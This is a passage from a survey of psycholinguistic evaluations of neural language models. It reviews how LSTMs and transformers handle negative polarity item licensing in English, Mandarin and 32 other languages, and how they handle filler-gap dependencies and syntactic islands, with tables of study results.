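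Hu and colleagues, who included polarity items in their 2020 tests, suggest one reason why position is hard to learn. A polarity item needs a licensor, but a licensor can appear without a polarity item, so "No authors have" can be followed by "ever" or by thousands of other words. In number agreement, by contrast, every present-tense verb after "The keys" has to be plural.

This affects how much a network gains in training from getting the rule right. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a misplaced "no" raises the probability of "ever" from 0.001 to 0.004, and some other word comes next. If the network takes the extra probability evenly from all other words, the surprisal of the actual next word rises by only about 0.004 bits. A network that gives singular and plural verbs equal probability loses a full bit whenever it has to predict one. Training therefore puts much less pressure on a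 network to correct the error with "ever" than the error with verb agreement.

Futrell and colleagues examined the Japanese word "shika" ("only"), which requires a negated verb later in the same clause. "Bus-shika ko-nakat-ta" means "Only the bus came", and the sentence is ungrammatical without the negation "nakat". They trained an LSTM on Japanese Wikipedia and measured how "shika" changed the surprisal of the verbs after it.

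In simple sentences, the network predicted a negated verb after "shika". In sentences with an embedded clause, it often predicted the negation in the wrong place. When "shika" was on an indirect object in the main clause, the network predicted negation on the embedded verb, which comes before the main verb. When "shika" was in the embedded clause and the verb there was not negated, the network then predicted negation on the main verb. This last result is less secure than the English ones, because linguists report that negation on the main verb is more acceptable when "shika" is on the embedded subject than when it is on an embedded object. Still, the network learned that a negation must follow "shika" without reliably learning which clause it belongs in, so optionality does not fully explain the English errors.

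### Does training on phrase trees help?

If networks fail because word sequences give them too little evidence about position, training on sentence structure should help. Wilcox and colleagues tested this with three recurrent networks and the same 950,000 words of parsed news text:

- An ordinary LSTM received only the words.
- A recurrent neural network grammar, the kind of network that builds phrase trees, combined each finished phrase into a single vector. After "The senator that supported no measure", the whole subject becomes one unit next to the verb.
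- A third network predicted the words and the steps for building the tree, but it did not combine phrases into single vectors.

They wrote 27 sets of test sentences in the same two-by-two design. To measure the effect of position, they counted how often the polarity item was more probable with "no" on the subject than with "no" in the relative clause. For "ever", the network that combined phrases was right 85 percent of the time, and the other tree-trained network was right 88 percent of the time. Both did significantly better than the LSTM.

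For "any", no network did significantly better than chance, even though "any" occurs 727 times in the training text and "ever" only 123 times. "Any" and its relatives also have uses that need no negation, as in "I will eat anything fried", and Wilcox and colleagues suggest that these uses make the rule harder to learn.

Even for "ever", the misplaced "no" still lowered surprisal in both tree-trained networks, though less than the correctly placed one did. The networks had therefore not learned to disregard a "no" in the wrong position. As in the test by Hu and colleagues, a network could also score well simply by expecting "ever" after an initial "No".

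Combining phrases into single vectors made no measurable difference. It had made a large difference to number agreement in the 2018 work by Kuncoro and colleagues, where an LSTM trained on trees written out as symbols did not improve. The polarity test has only 27 sets of sentences, so 85 and 88 percent differ by about one set. That is enough to show that training on trees helped, but too few to detect a modest difference between the two tree-trained networks.

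Hu and colleagues later included a recurrent neural network grammar, which builds trees, in their comparison. The kind of network made little difference on their licensing tests, and building trees gave no clear advantage. Their pass mark was stricter than that of Wilcox and colleagues. The published averages also combine four test sets on polarity items with six on reflexive pronouns, so an advantage limited to "ever" could easily disappear.

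### Transformers on the same contrast

Warstadt and colleagues tested the transformer BERT on 136,000 generated sentences with "any" or "ever" and nine kinds of licensing context. To take the polarity item out of the licensor's scope, they typically moved it in front of the licensor, as in "Those boys ever wonder whether the doctors went to an art gallery". A model can detect this error from word order alone, so they also tested BERT on 104 sentences from Wilcox and colleagues, which include licensors that come before the polarity item but are in the wrong structural position to license it.

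They used five methods, and the results differed considerably. When they trained BERT to judge sentences and compared its scores for the two sentences in a pair, it was almost perfect, including on scope. It did worse when it had to classify both sentences correctly. Simple classifiers trained on BERT's internal vectors nearly always detected whether a sentence contained a licensor, but were inconsistent at detecting whether the polarity item was in the licensor's scope.

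Warstadt and colleagues conclude that BERT identifies polarity items and licensors better than it identifies the licensors' scope. Detecting a licensor is also much less impressive, because a baseline that ignored word order could do it almost perfectly. The only method that used BERT's own word predictions could not test scope, because it required sentences that differed in a single word, and scope changes with a word's position.

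On most of the generated sentences, BERT did better after training on similar polarity sentences than after training on general examples from the linguistics literature, but the general examples worked better on the 104 added sentences. One likely explanation is that the polarity sentences rewarded attention to word order, which doesn't help when the misplaced licensor comes first. According to *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), Warstadt and Bowman later found that BERT also responds to licensors in the wrong position.

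*Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (Zhang, Gibson and Davis, 2023) measured this in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-3, using 32 sets of sentences like "The hunter who no villager believed to be trustworthy will ever shoot a bear". All four transformers found "ever" much less surprising when "no" was on the subject than when there was no negation. But "no" in the relative clause also lowered the surprisal of "ever" in all four, and so did "never". The transformers therefore still made the error that Futrell and colleagues found in LSTMs, even though they have direct access to earlier words.

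When Zhang and colleagues scored whole sentences instead, the effect of the misplaced "no" disappeared. But the sentences with and without "no" in the relative clause already differ before "ever", so surprisal at "ever" measures the effect of the misplaced "no" more directly.

In the tests by Hu and colleagues, the two LSTMs that Futrell and colleagues had examined did particularly poorly on licensing, while the published GPT-2 models did best. This is compatible with the results of Zhang and colleagues, because a model can pass the tests even if a misplaced "no" partly distorts its predictions. GPT-2 may therefore follow the structural condition more closely than the LSTMs do, but not fully.

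Newer models do very well on simpler polarity tests. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve multilingual transformers with up to 70 billion parameters, and all scored above 98 percent on English. A model based on counts of five-word sequences scored 62.3 percent on the same pairs. Across the whole benchmark, every model's accuracy fell as the distance between licensor and polarity item grew, but it fell less in larger models.

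These pairs cannot show whether the models respect the structural condition, because the wrong sentences either lack the licensor or have another word in its place. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar contrast, replacing "Only" with "Even" at the start of a sentence and comparing "any" with "some". A model that accepts a polarity item after any earlier licensor can pass both kinds of test.

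Güven and colleagues illustrate long dependencies with "No woman who struggles with the condition of lactose intolerance ever drinks milk". Researchers could easily add the missing test by comparing the surprisal of "ever" in "The woman who no doctor has treated ever drinks milk" and "The woman who the doctor has treated ever drinks milk". If a current model respects the structural condition, the surprisal should be the same or nearly the same in both sentences.

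## What rule do models learn for negative polarity items, in English and in other languages?

English polarity items can follow words such as "rarely", "if" and "only", as well as "no" and "not", and they can appear in questions. A model has to learn which contexts permit them and where the licensor must be. It could memorise the contexts one by one or learn a property they share. Linguists have proposed two such properties, but neither fits every case.

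### Two theories of licensing

In 1979, the linguist William Ladusaw tied polarity items to downward-entailing contexts, in which whatever is true of a set is also true of its subsets. Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021), in *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, illustrate the idea with cookies. If Mary didn't eat cookies, then she didn't eat chocolate cookies, and "Mary didn't eat any cookies" is acceptable. If Mary did eat cookies, they may all have been plain, so the inference fails, and "Mary ate any cookies" is unacceptable. In general, a context C is downward-entailing if

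C(B) entails C(A) whenever A is a subset of B

Here B would be the cookies and A the chocolate ones.

Negative polarity items such as "ever" do not always need a downward-entailing context. *Introduction to Semantics* (Esipova, Theiler and Champollion, 2020) gives the example "Exactly two people have ever seen the Loch Ness monster", which is acceptable even though "exactly two people" does not create such a context. If exactly two people saw an animal, it does not follow that exactly two saw a dog, because one of them may have seen a cat. Bylinina, Alexandropoulou and Sudo point out in *Priming NPI Acceptability Judgments* that Russian has polarity items that behave the same way.

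Polarity items are also unacceptable in some downward-entailing contexts. Buccola and Crnič give the example "John didn't drink any whisky and the soda", where "any" is in the scope of "not" but "and" keeps "not" from licensing it.

Anastasia Giannakidou developed the other theory in the 1990s. It ties many polarity items to nonveridical contexts, which do not entail that the event described happened. "If Tom bought anything, please tell me" and "Did Tom buy anything?" both leave open whether Tom bought something. Questions fit this theory more easily than the first theory, because a question is neither true nor false and so has no ordinary entailments.

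*Mandarin Wh-Indefinites Follow Nonveridicality in Multilingual LLMs, Unlike English any* (Tang, 2026) gives examples in which nonveridicality does not predict whether English "any" is acceptable. "Perhaps" leaves open whether Tom bought something, but "Perhaps Tom bought anything" is unacceptable. "Only Tom bought anything" is acceptable even though it entails that Tom bought something.

"Only" is a problem for the first theory too. If only Tom bought fruit, it doesn't follow that only Tom bought apples, since Tom may have bought pears instead. In 1999, Kai von Fintel proposed checking the inference only in cases where Tom did buy apples, and in those cases it holds. Under this weaker test, "only", "the first to" and "regret" all count as downward-entailing.

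| Context | Downward-entailing | Nonveridical | Allows "any" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom didn't buy ... | yes | yes | yes |
| If Tom bought ... | yes | yes | yes |
| Perhaps Tom bought ... | no | yes | no |
| Only Tom bought ... | yes, by the weaker test | no | yes |

The two theories agree on the most common contexts, so testing a model only on negation and conditionals can't show which property it has learned, or whether it has learned either.

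### A shared signal inside an LSTM

Jumelet and colleagues looked for the first property in LSTMs with the same design and training text as Gulordava and colleagues' English model. They took their test sentences from a collection that Warstadt and colleagues had built for BERT. It pairs each of nine kinds of licensing context with a similar context that does not license polarity items, such as "A lady rarely" with "A lady sometimes".

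They trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two types of context from the LSTM's internal state just before the polarity item. The classifier was 97 percent accurate when its training data included examples of all nine kinds. It could have reached that figure by using nine unrelated signals, so they also trained it on eight kinds and tested it on the ninth.

They separately tested whether the LSTM gave the polarity item a higher probability in the licensing context. Then they trained new LSTMs on text from which they had removed every sentence with a polarity item after one kind of licensor. For adverbs, they kept sentences like "Mary rarely ate cookies" but removed those like "Mary rarely ate any cookies". If a new LSTM still predicted "any" after "rarely", it must have generalised from other contexts.

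The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Licensing context and its partner | Classifier, context unseen in its training | LSTM, full text | LSTM, no polarity items in this context |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher / Some teacher | 97 | 93 | 89 |
| Only the boys / Even the boys | 94 | 84 | 74 |
| A lady rarely / A lady sometimes | 93 | 88 | 81 |
| wonder whether the lady / say that the lady | 93 | 85 | 83 |
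| was not saying / was really saying | 91 | 82 | 69 |
| If the dancers / While the dancers | 81 | 80 | 65 |
| Did the boy / The boy did | 80 | 72 | 68 |
| Every senator who / Some senator who | 78 | 79 | 69 |
| the oldest dish that / the old dish that | 66 | 76 | 72 |

The classifier's success with unseen contexts shows that the LSTM represented most of them in a similar way. The LSTM's predictions also generalized to contexts where it had never seen a polarity item. Its average accuracy fell from 82 to 74 percent in these contexts, so it kept about three quarters of its advantage over chance. Jumelet and colleagues call the drop slight and attribute it to associations between particular words. With "if", however, accuracy fell by 15 points and the LSTM lost half of its advantage.

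Superlatives such as "the oldest" don't fit the idea of a single signal. The classifier hardly worked on them, but the LSTM's preference for "ever" was almost unchanged after the filtering. The LSTM must have relied on some other similarity, unless the filter missed examples.

The researchers also tested whether the LSTM uses the signal when it predicts polarity items. They ranked the 50,000 words in its vocabulary by how closely each word's output vector aligned with the classifier's weights. Eleven polarity items had a median rank of 9, where the best possible median was 6.

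This match may show only that the classifier detected when a polarity item was likely, because it read the state at the point where one comes next. Jumelet and colleagues addressed this by training LSTMs on text without any of 40 common polarity items. A classifier still separated the two types of context with 95 percent accuracy, so the LSTM does not need these items to learn the distinction.

It is still unclear what distinction the LSTM has learned. It may have learned which inferences each context allows, or only that "rarely", "no" and "not" behave alike in other respects. Jumelet and colleagues raise this question themselves. None of the nine kinds of context uses a word like "perhaps", the case that best separates the two theories.

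### Do the contexts help one another in training?

If a model learns one property for all contexts, examples of a common context should help it learn a rare one. *Language Modelling as a Multi-Task Problem* tests this with the same type of LSTM and the same nine kinds of context. In the training text, "not" licensed a polarity item in 712 of every 100,000 sentences, while simple questions did so in 10.

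The researchers saved the LSTM every 100 steps and counted how many examples of each context it had seen by the time it reached 95 percent of its final accuracy. The LSTM needed fewer examples of rarer contexts, with a correlation of 0.89 between a context's frequency and the number of examples needed.

That correlation doesn't show that learning one context helped the LSTM learn the others. The correlation would be nearly perfect even if the LSTM had learned all nine at the same moment for unrelated reasons. By then it would have seen 71 times as many examples with "not" as with simple questions, because examples with "not" are more common. The study acknowledges a similar problem, that an LSTM has learned more about English in general by the time it encounters a rare context.

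A second experiment deals with this better. For each context, the researchers trained LSTMs on text in which polarity items occurred only in that context. They replaced sentences that had polarity items in other contexts with neutral sentences of the same length. In seven of the nine cases, the LSTM trained on all contexts learned faster and ended with higher accuracy than the one trained on a single context. The benefit of training on all contexts was larger for rarer contexts.

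This is good evidence that experience with one context helps with another, but the help need not come from a property the licensors share. An LSTM that sees polarity items only in simple questions loses more than 99 percent of its licensed examples, so it has much less chance to learn which words are polarity items. More examples of "ever" after "not" could help it learn this, even if it learned each licensor separately.

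### Words with different requirements

Both LSTM studies treat polarity items as one class with one set of licensors. DeCarlo, Palmer and colleagues (2023) point out in *NPIs Aren't Exactly Easy* that English is less regular. "None of the students have exactly been getting good grades" is acceptable, but "I wonder whether the students have exactly been getting good grades" is not, even though indirect questions license "ever". DeCarlo and colleagues tested eight words in nine contexts, using judgments that draw on a linguist's corpus study.

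| Polarity item | Where it is acceptable |
|---|---|
| any, ever | all nine contexts |
| remotely, "any" as in "any better" | all except superlatives |
| yet | all except "which" questions and after "all of the ... that" |
| anymore, squat | under negation and after "the only ... that" |
| exactly | only under negation |

Negative polarity items can't be neatly ranked from strict to flexible. "Yet" is acceptable after a superlative but not after "all of the ... that", while "any" in "any better" shows the opposite pattern. So even a theory that assigns each word a minimum strength of licensor does not describe all the facts.

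DeCarlo and colleagues tested 89 transformers with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters. For each word and context, they took the word's log probability in a sentence such as "No laws have done any harm" and subtracted its log probability in the unlicensed "The laws have done any harm". They then correlated these differences with the yes-or-no judgments. A high correlation means that a model raised the word's probability mainly in the contexts where people accept it.

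The results varied widely from word to word. In models that predict the next word, "ever" had a fairly high correlation at all sizes and "yet" a much lower one. Correlations were generally higher for larger models and for words with more acceptable contexts. "Exactly" was an exception, with only one acceptable context but one of the highest correlations. Güven and colleagues cite the study as showing that words with fewer contexts are easier, which fits "exactly" but contradicts the overall trend.

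The trend itself is uncertain, because it held for only one of the three types of transformer when DeCarlo and colleagues analysed them separately. They also don't explain how they calculated scores for "any" and "ever". Both words are acceptable in all nine contexts, and the published method leaves the unlicensed baseline out of the correlation, so there are no unacceptable cases to compare with the acceptable ones.

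Of the contexts tested, models did best with conditionals, perhaps because "if" identifies them clearly. For models that predict the next word, the correlation after "I wonder which" was near zero. Models also tended to do better in contexts that are more common in ordinary text. In two parsed corpora, conditionals occurred 1,960 times and "only" with a phrase in its scope occurred 142 times.

These findings are compatible with the evidence for a shared signal, because a model could have a general category of licensing contexts and still learn restrictions for individual words. The category alone would lead a model to accept "exactly" in questions, so a model that correctly rejects it there has learned something about the word itself. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* contrasts the two lines of work and tests the question by changing values inside the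 network.

### Polarity items in 33 languages

Nearly all of this evidence is about English. BLiMPPI, which Güven and colleagues released in October 2026, has 12,866 minimal pairs in 33 languages. Most of the pairs come from parsed corpora of real text. A program finds a polarity item, searches the sentence's structure for its licensor, and removes the licensor or replaces it with a word that doesn't license the item. For example, removing the negative suffix from the Turkish "Ahmet hiçbir şey yapmadı" ("Ahmet didn't do anything") produces the ungrammatical "Ahmet hiçbir şey yaptı".

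The rule is simpler in many of these languages than in English. In Polish, "nikt" ("nobody") needs a negated verb, as in "Nikt nie przyszedł" ("Nobody came", literally "nobody not came"). Questions and conditionals rarely license such words. Of the pairs, 10,014 come from languages of this type.

Güven and colleagues tested twelve multilingual language models and two single-language Goldfish models. They also trained a baseline on five-word sequences for each language and divided the pairs by whether this baseline chose the right sentence. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the languages.

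| Model | All pairs | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 97.9 | 98.9 | 96.1 |
| Apertus, 70 billion | 96.8 | 97.9 | 94.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 94.6 | 96.9 | 90.0 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 87.9 | 92.5 | 79.4 |
| Average of the twelve multilingual models | 92.0 | 94.5 | 87.7 |
| Goldfish, 1 gigabyte of text | 94.8 | 98.5 | 87.8 |
| Goldfish, 100 megabytes | 86.5 | 93.5 | 73.6 |
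| Five-word baseline | 63.2 | 100 | 0 |

The last column is the most informative because short word sequences favour the wrong sentence in almost all of its pairs. The multilingual models still chose the right sentence 87.7 percent of the time, so they must be using information from further away or from more general patterns. But they made more mistakes on these pairs than on the others, so local sequences still affected their scores. In Gemma, this difference in accuracy shrank from 13.1 points in the smallest model to 2.8 in the largest.

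Some of this effect may come from the scoring. Güven and colleagues compare whole sentences, so the result for each pair also depends on how common the words around the missing licensor are. The averages give each language equal weight, even though Russian has 4,199 pairs and Indonesian only six.

Models are less accurate when the licensor and polarity item are farther apart. Like the baseline results, this suggests that the models have not learned a rule based on meaning or structure, because such a rule would apply regardless of the number of words in between.

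### Are words with more licensors harder?

BLiMPPI also allows a broader version of the question about "exactly" and "ever". Güven and colleagues measured how varied each item's contexts are with its licensing entropy:

H = −Σ *p*ₑ log₂ *p*ₑ

Here *p*ₑ is the share of the item's occurrences that fall in context *e*, and the sum is over all contexts. An item that occurs only under negation has an entropy of 0 bits. An item that occurs half the time under negation and half the time in questions has an entropy of 1 bit. An item spread evenly over four contexts has an entropy of 2 bits.

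If models learned each combination of item and context separately, items with higher entropy should be harder. They were significantly harder for only two models, the larger Goldfish and the largest Gemma. Models that did better in languages with more text online also did better on items with higher entropy. Many of the items with the highest entropy are Dutch or English, and the large amount of text these models have seen in such languages may hide any difficulty that the varied contexts cause.

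The measure is also rough because it puts every occurrence outside a recognised context into one leftover group. In languages like English, the program recognised a licensing context for only 56 percent of occurrences, so the leftover group can contain occurrences whose licensor the program missed and uses of words like "any" that need no licensor. Only 89 of the 173 items occurred often enough to include.

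If a wider range of licensors made the rule harder to learn, models should do better on languages like Polish than on languages like English. The Goldfish models and the baseline did score 3 to 4 points higher on languages like Polish, but the multilingual models' average differed by only 0.3 points between the two groups.

Models can learn the basic pattern from little text. Güven and colleagues tested small models for seven languages, each trained for ten passes over the equivalent of 20 million English words. All ended well above chance, and all but the Turkish model improved little after the fifth saved version. The Turkish model did not rise above chance until the fourth saved version.

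Turkish polarity items mostly follow a regular pattern, so Turkish probably came last because of how its words are built. The negative suffix "-ma" looks the same as a suffix that turns verbs into nouns. "Duymadı" means "did not hear" and "duymayı" means "hearing", but the Goldfish models split both into "duyma" and an ending. A model therefore needs the ending to determine whether "duyma" is negative.

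BLiMPPI has no pairs that move the licensor out of scope, and none for conditionals or comparatives, which are hard to turn into minimal pairs. Most of its sentences depend on negation, where the two theories of licensing make the same prediction.

### "Perhaps" in Mandarin and English

Mandarin data can distinguish between the theories. The word "shenme" usually means "what", but in some contexts, such as after "keneng" ("perhaps"), it means "something". For example, "Zhang Wei zuotian keneng mai le shenme dongxi" means "Zhang Wei perhaps bought something yesterday". The contexts that license this use are broadly the nonveridical ones, unlike those that license English "any".

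In a study from November 2026, Tang used this difference to test whether multilingual models apply the English rule to Mandarin. Tang gave twelve open models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, matched sentences in both languages. The test used 48 basic sentences in 21 contexts. Half of the sentences were about things ("shenme", "anything") and half about people ("shei", "anyone").

A bare Mandarin sentence with "shenme" can be read as a question, such as "What did Zhang Wei buy yesterday?" To rule out that reading, nearly all the sentences that weren't meant as questions or conditionals ended with "and then went home".

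Whole-sentence probabilities would also reflect how common "perhaps" is and how plausible the purchase is. Tang therefore compared each sentence with one that had "those things" instead of "anything", and subtracted the same comparison for a plain statement:

effect = [log P("anything") − log P("those things")] in the context − [log P("anything") − log P("those things")] in a plain statement

This is called a difference in differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that replacing "those things" with "anything" lowers the log probability by 10 in a plain statement but by only 2 under negation. The effect of negation is then 8. If the replacement also lowers it by 10 after "perhaps", the effect of "perhaps" is 0. Dividing each context's average effect by that of negation gives that context's licensing strength, where 1 means as strong as negation and 0 means no better than a plain statement.

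This works only if a model responds to negation. Eleven models passed a check on negation and yes-or-no questions in both languages. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters failed because negation had no reliable effect on its Mandarin predictions. The table shows the average strength for the other eleven.

| English example | Mandarin "shenme" and "shei" | English "anything" and "anyone" |
|---|---|---|
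| Perhaps Tom bought anything | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Tom surely bought anything | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Tom apparently bought anything | 1.53 | 0.03 |
| Only Tom bought anything | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Tom was the first to buy anything | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Tom regretted having bought anything | 0.13 | 0.25 |

All eleven models, including the smallest, licensed the Mandarin words in the first three contexts but did not license "any" there. In Mandarin, adverbs that leave no doubt about the event, such as "indeed" and "secretly", had a weaker effect, so the models were not just responding to an extra adverb before the verb.

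The English results were weaker. After "only", ten of the eleven models reliably preferred "any", but the average preference was about a third as strong as under negation. Tang had decided in advance that at least half the models should show a clear English advantage in two of the last three contexts, but only three did. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, which Tang tested separately, did no better at this than the smaller Qwen models.

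Part of the reason is that several models also allowed the Mandarin words after "only" and "the first to". This may not be a mistake. A native speaker accepted most of these sentences when the context suggested a particular person, such as someone the speaker had hoped to meet. That speaker was one of the study's authors and the only human judge, so the predictions for these Mandarin sentences are less certain than those for "perhaps".

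The English result was clearer when Tang prompted the models to choose the more natural of two sentences. Eight models passed the check on negation in both languages. All eight showed the expected English advantage after "only", seven after "the first to" and six after "regret". As in Pasternak's experiment on emphasis, probabilities may understate the distinctions the models can make when prompted.

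### What happens when an internal signal is removed?

A model could behave differently in two languages and still use one English-based signal, which it overrides in Mandarin. To look for such a signal, Tang recorded the models' internal states just before the object. For each language, Tang averaged the states under negation, in questions and in conditionals, then subtracted the average state in plain statements and after adverbs like "indeed" to get a licensing direction.

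Removing the direction from an internal state **h** works as follows, where **u** is the direction scaled to length 1:

new **h** = **h** − (**h**·**u**) **u**

This deletes the part of the state along **u** and leaves the rest unchanged. Tang did this at every layer and word, and compared the results with those for 20 random directions.

Removing the English direction weakened the effect of English negation in all eleven models, by between 21 and 76 percent. In eight models it also weakened the licensing of "any" after "only", "the first to" and "regret", contexts not used to define the direction. This supports the idea that several English contexts share a signal, as in the LSTMs. But only four models showed a greater weakening of the effect of Mandarin negation than removing a random direction would cause.

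The other seven models don't all count as evidence for separate signals. In four of the Qwen models, even the Mandarin direction had no effect on Mandarin licensing, so the method had not found the relevant signal. Of the seven models where the Mandarin direction did work, only one behaved as if both languages used the same signal. In three, the English direction did not affect Mandarin negation. In the remaining three, it affected Mandarin negation but affected "perhaps" and similar adverbs less.

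Some evidence also suggests that the English and Mandarin directions overlap. When Tang added the Mandarin direction to plain English statements instead of removing it, "any" became more likely in nine of the eleven models. The two directions may share a component for negation that affects the probability of English "any".

The removal results also depend on a change to the scoring method. Tang had planned to score only the object, but the effect of an unlicensed "shenme" appears later, when the words after it show that the sentence is not a question. After seeing the first model's results, Tang added those words to the score. On the original measure, the comparison between languages was inconclusive. The evidence for separate internal signals is therefore weaker than the evidence that models behave differently in the two languages.

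### Can a single rule explain the results?

The Mandarin results show that a single rule can't explain both languages, at least for these models. A downward-entailing rule would wrongly reject "shenme" after "perhaps", and a nonveridical rule would wrongly accept "any" there. It is harder to tell whether the models learned a general nonveridical rule for Mandarin or learned "perhaps", "surely" and "apparently" separately, because each word could have occurred with "shenme" in the training text. Researchers could test this with the method of Jumelet and colleagues, by training a model on Mandarin text that never has "shenme" after "perhaps" and checking whether it still accepts the combination.

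For English, that method has already shown that LSTMs generalise across contexts. Their behaviour fits downward entailment better than nonveridicality, because they treat "only" as a licensor. The transformers in Tang's study also accept "any" after "only" but not after "perhaps". However, licensing varies in strength in a way that neither theory predicts. "Only" raised the probability of "ever" in 84 percent of the LSTM's test pairs, about as often as "not" did, but that figure ignores the size of the preference. Tang's measure includes it, and by that measure "only" is a much weaker licensor than negation.

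Frequency is a likely reason. In the LSTMs' training text, "not" licensed a polarity item about eight times as often as "only". A model that had learned downward entailment as an all-or-nothing property should respond to both words about equally, however often it had seen each with "any".

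## Do models link question words to gaps and pronouns to the right nouns?

A licensor can appear without a polarity item, but a question word and its gap must occur together. In "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise", "what" stands for the object of "devoured", and the gap is the empty object position right after that verb. Linguists call "what" the filler and the link between the two a filler–gap dependency. Changing "what" to "that" makes the sentence ungrammatical because the gap no longer has a filler. Adding "a gazelle" after "devoured" also makes it ungrammatical, because "what" no longer has a gap.

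### Testing both directions at once

Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, point out that a network can learn to link a question word to its gap only by generalising about something absent. They test for this link with four versions of each sentence.

| | Object present | Object missing |
|---|---|---|
| "that" | A. I know that the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise | C. I know that the lion devoured at sunrise (ungrammatical) |
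| "what" | B. I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise (ungrammatical) | D. I know what the lion devoured at sunrise |

With S for the surprisal of the words after the possible gap, they calculate

interaction = (S(B) − S(A)) − (S(D) − S(C))

The first bracket measures how much "what" raises surprisal when the object is present, and should be positive. The second should be negative, because "what" should make "at sunrise" less surprising directly after "devoured". In an invented example, "what" raises surprisal from 10 to 11 bits when there is an object and lowers it from 12 to 8 when there is none. The interaction is then 1 − (−4) = 5 bits, compared with zero for a model that ignores the filler.

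The first bracket is usually the smaller one, and its value can be low even for a model that has learned the rule. "I know what the lion devoured a gazelle" can still be completed grammatically, for instance by adding "with", so the object is unexpected but not yet an error.

### What two LSTMs learned

Wilcox and colleagues tested two English LSTMs, one that Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia and a much larger one from Google. Both showed a clear interaction between question words and gaps, whether the gap was the subject, the object or the object of a preposition. The interaction was exactly zero for a model that counts five-word sequences.

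Adding up to 12 words between the filler and the gap did not consistently weaken the effect. The networks had also learned that one filler normally goes with one gap. In "I know what devoured at sunrise", where both the subject and the object of "devoured" are missing, the interaction at the second gap was much lower.

Some parts of a sentence cannot contain the gap. The linguist John Ross described several of them in 1967 and called them islands. One is a clause beginning with "after", so "I know what the patron got mad after the librarian placed on the shelf" is ungrammatical. A gap inside an island is wrong with or without a filler. A model that has learned this should not link fillers to gaps inside islands, so the interaction should fall to zero there. Wilcox and colleagues accepted any significant fall as evidence of learning, because people don't reject every island violation outright.

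By that standard, both LSTMs had learned that clauses with "after" or "while" are islands, and they mostly treated relative clauses as islands too. The Google network also treated clauses with "whether" as islands. The result for the Wikipedia network was less clear, because it predicted gaps only weakly even in ordinary clauses with "that".

Neither network learned that English allows a gap inside the object, as in "I know who the family bought the painting by", but not inside the subject, as in "I know who the painting by fetched a high price". The Google network linked the question word to the gap about equally well in both positions, while the Wikipedia network weakened the link in both. Overall, the Google network was no more like a person than the Wikipedia network, despite having many more units and much more training text.

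### Is it the island or just a complicated sentence?

A smaller interaction could also mean that the network fails to track the filler whenever the sentence gets complicated. Using other tests, Chowdhury and Zamparelli had concluded in 2018 that networks respond to complexity and word position and have not learned a general rule about islands.

*What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (2019) introduced a control using pronouns to test whether models lose the filler inside islands because islands are complex. After "the actress", a model should give "her" a higher probability than "his", even inside an island. For example, "The actress got mad after they insulted her performance" is grammatical, although "her" is inside an "after" clause. If complexity were the problem, the model should lose the actress's gender in the same places where it loses the filler. But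 LSTMs still carried some gender expectations into islands.

Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2024) used this control in *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*, a larger study of GPT-2, GPT-3 and both LSTMs. GPT-2 was trained on about 8 billion words and GPT-3 on about 114 billion. In the Google LSTM, a filler lowered the surprisal of the words after a missing subject by about 4 bits, making them roughly 16 times as likely.

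The table shows whether the link between filler and gap weakened significantly in each kind of island. All the examples are ungrammatical, and a blank marks the gap.

| Island | Example | Wikipedia LSTM | Google LSTM | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverbial clause | I know what the patron got mad after the librarian placed ___ on the shelf | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Relative clause | I know what the actress bought the painting that depicted ___ yesterday | yes | yes | yes | yes |
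| One half of a pair joined by "and" | I know what the man bought the painting and ___ at the antique shop | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "Whether" clause | I know who Alex said whether your friend insulted ___ yesterday | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Modifier without its noun | I know how expensive you bought ___ car last week | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Phrase inside a subject | I know who the painting by ___ fetched a high price | no | yes | yes | yes |
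| Clause as subject | I know who for the seniors to defeat ___ will be trivial | no | yes | no | yes |

Relative clauses count as two tests, one with "that" and one with "which", so the models passed 28 of 32. (The manuscript's summary swaps GPT-2's record with GPT-3's perfect one; the table follows the individual tests.) Gender expectations did not weaken in the islands where the study could test them, so complexity alone does not explain the results.

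A stricter criterion requires the filler's effect inside the island to be indistinguishable from zero, both in sentences with a gap and in sentences without one. The models met it in 42 of 64 cases. The Google LSTM did best with 12 of 16, followed by the Wikipedia LSTM with 11, GPT-2 with 10 and GPT-3 with 9. However, a model can also meet this criterion because the test sentences are too few or too noisy to reveal a real effect. The test of modifiers, for example, had 20 sets of sentences. The ranking is therefore poor evidence that LSTMs handle islands better than transformers, but it does show that training on more text brought no obvious gain.

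Wilcox, Futrell and Levy also nested up to five clauses, as in "I know who the footman believed the countess offended at the ball", which has two. All four networks still linked filler and gap at every depth, though the link began to weaken after one extra clause in GPT-2 and GPT-3, after two in the Wikipedia LSTM and after three in the Google LSTM. Deep nesting is rare. Only nine of about 100,000 sentences in a parsed corpus of speech to children have four layers of clauses. The networks had evidently learned something that carries over to sentences of a kind they had hardly ever seen.

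Models trained on little text struggle to link fillers to gaps in nested clauses. Wilcox and colleagues trained three small networks on 950,000 words in 2019. All three learned the basic link for subjects and objects, and the one that combines phrases into single vectors beat the plain LSTM in 8 of 13 grammatical conditions. But in the nested-clause test, neither of the networks trained on syntax trees showed a significant link when the gap was one clause deeper. Their apparent success on some islands is hard to interpret, because a network that cannot link a filler to a gap in any embedded clause will also seem to respect islands.

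### The dispute over parasitic gaps

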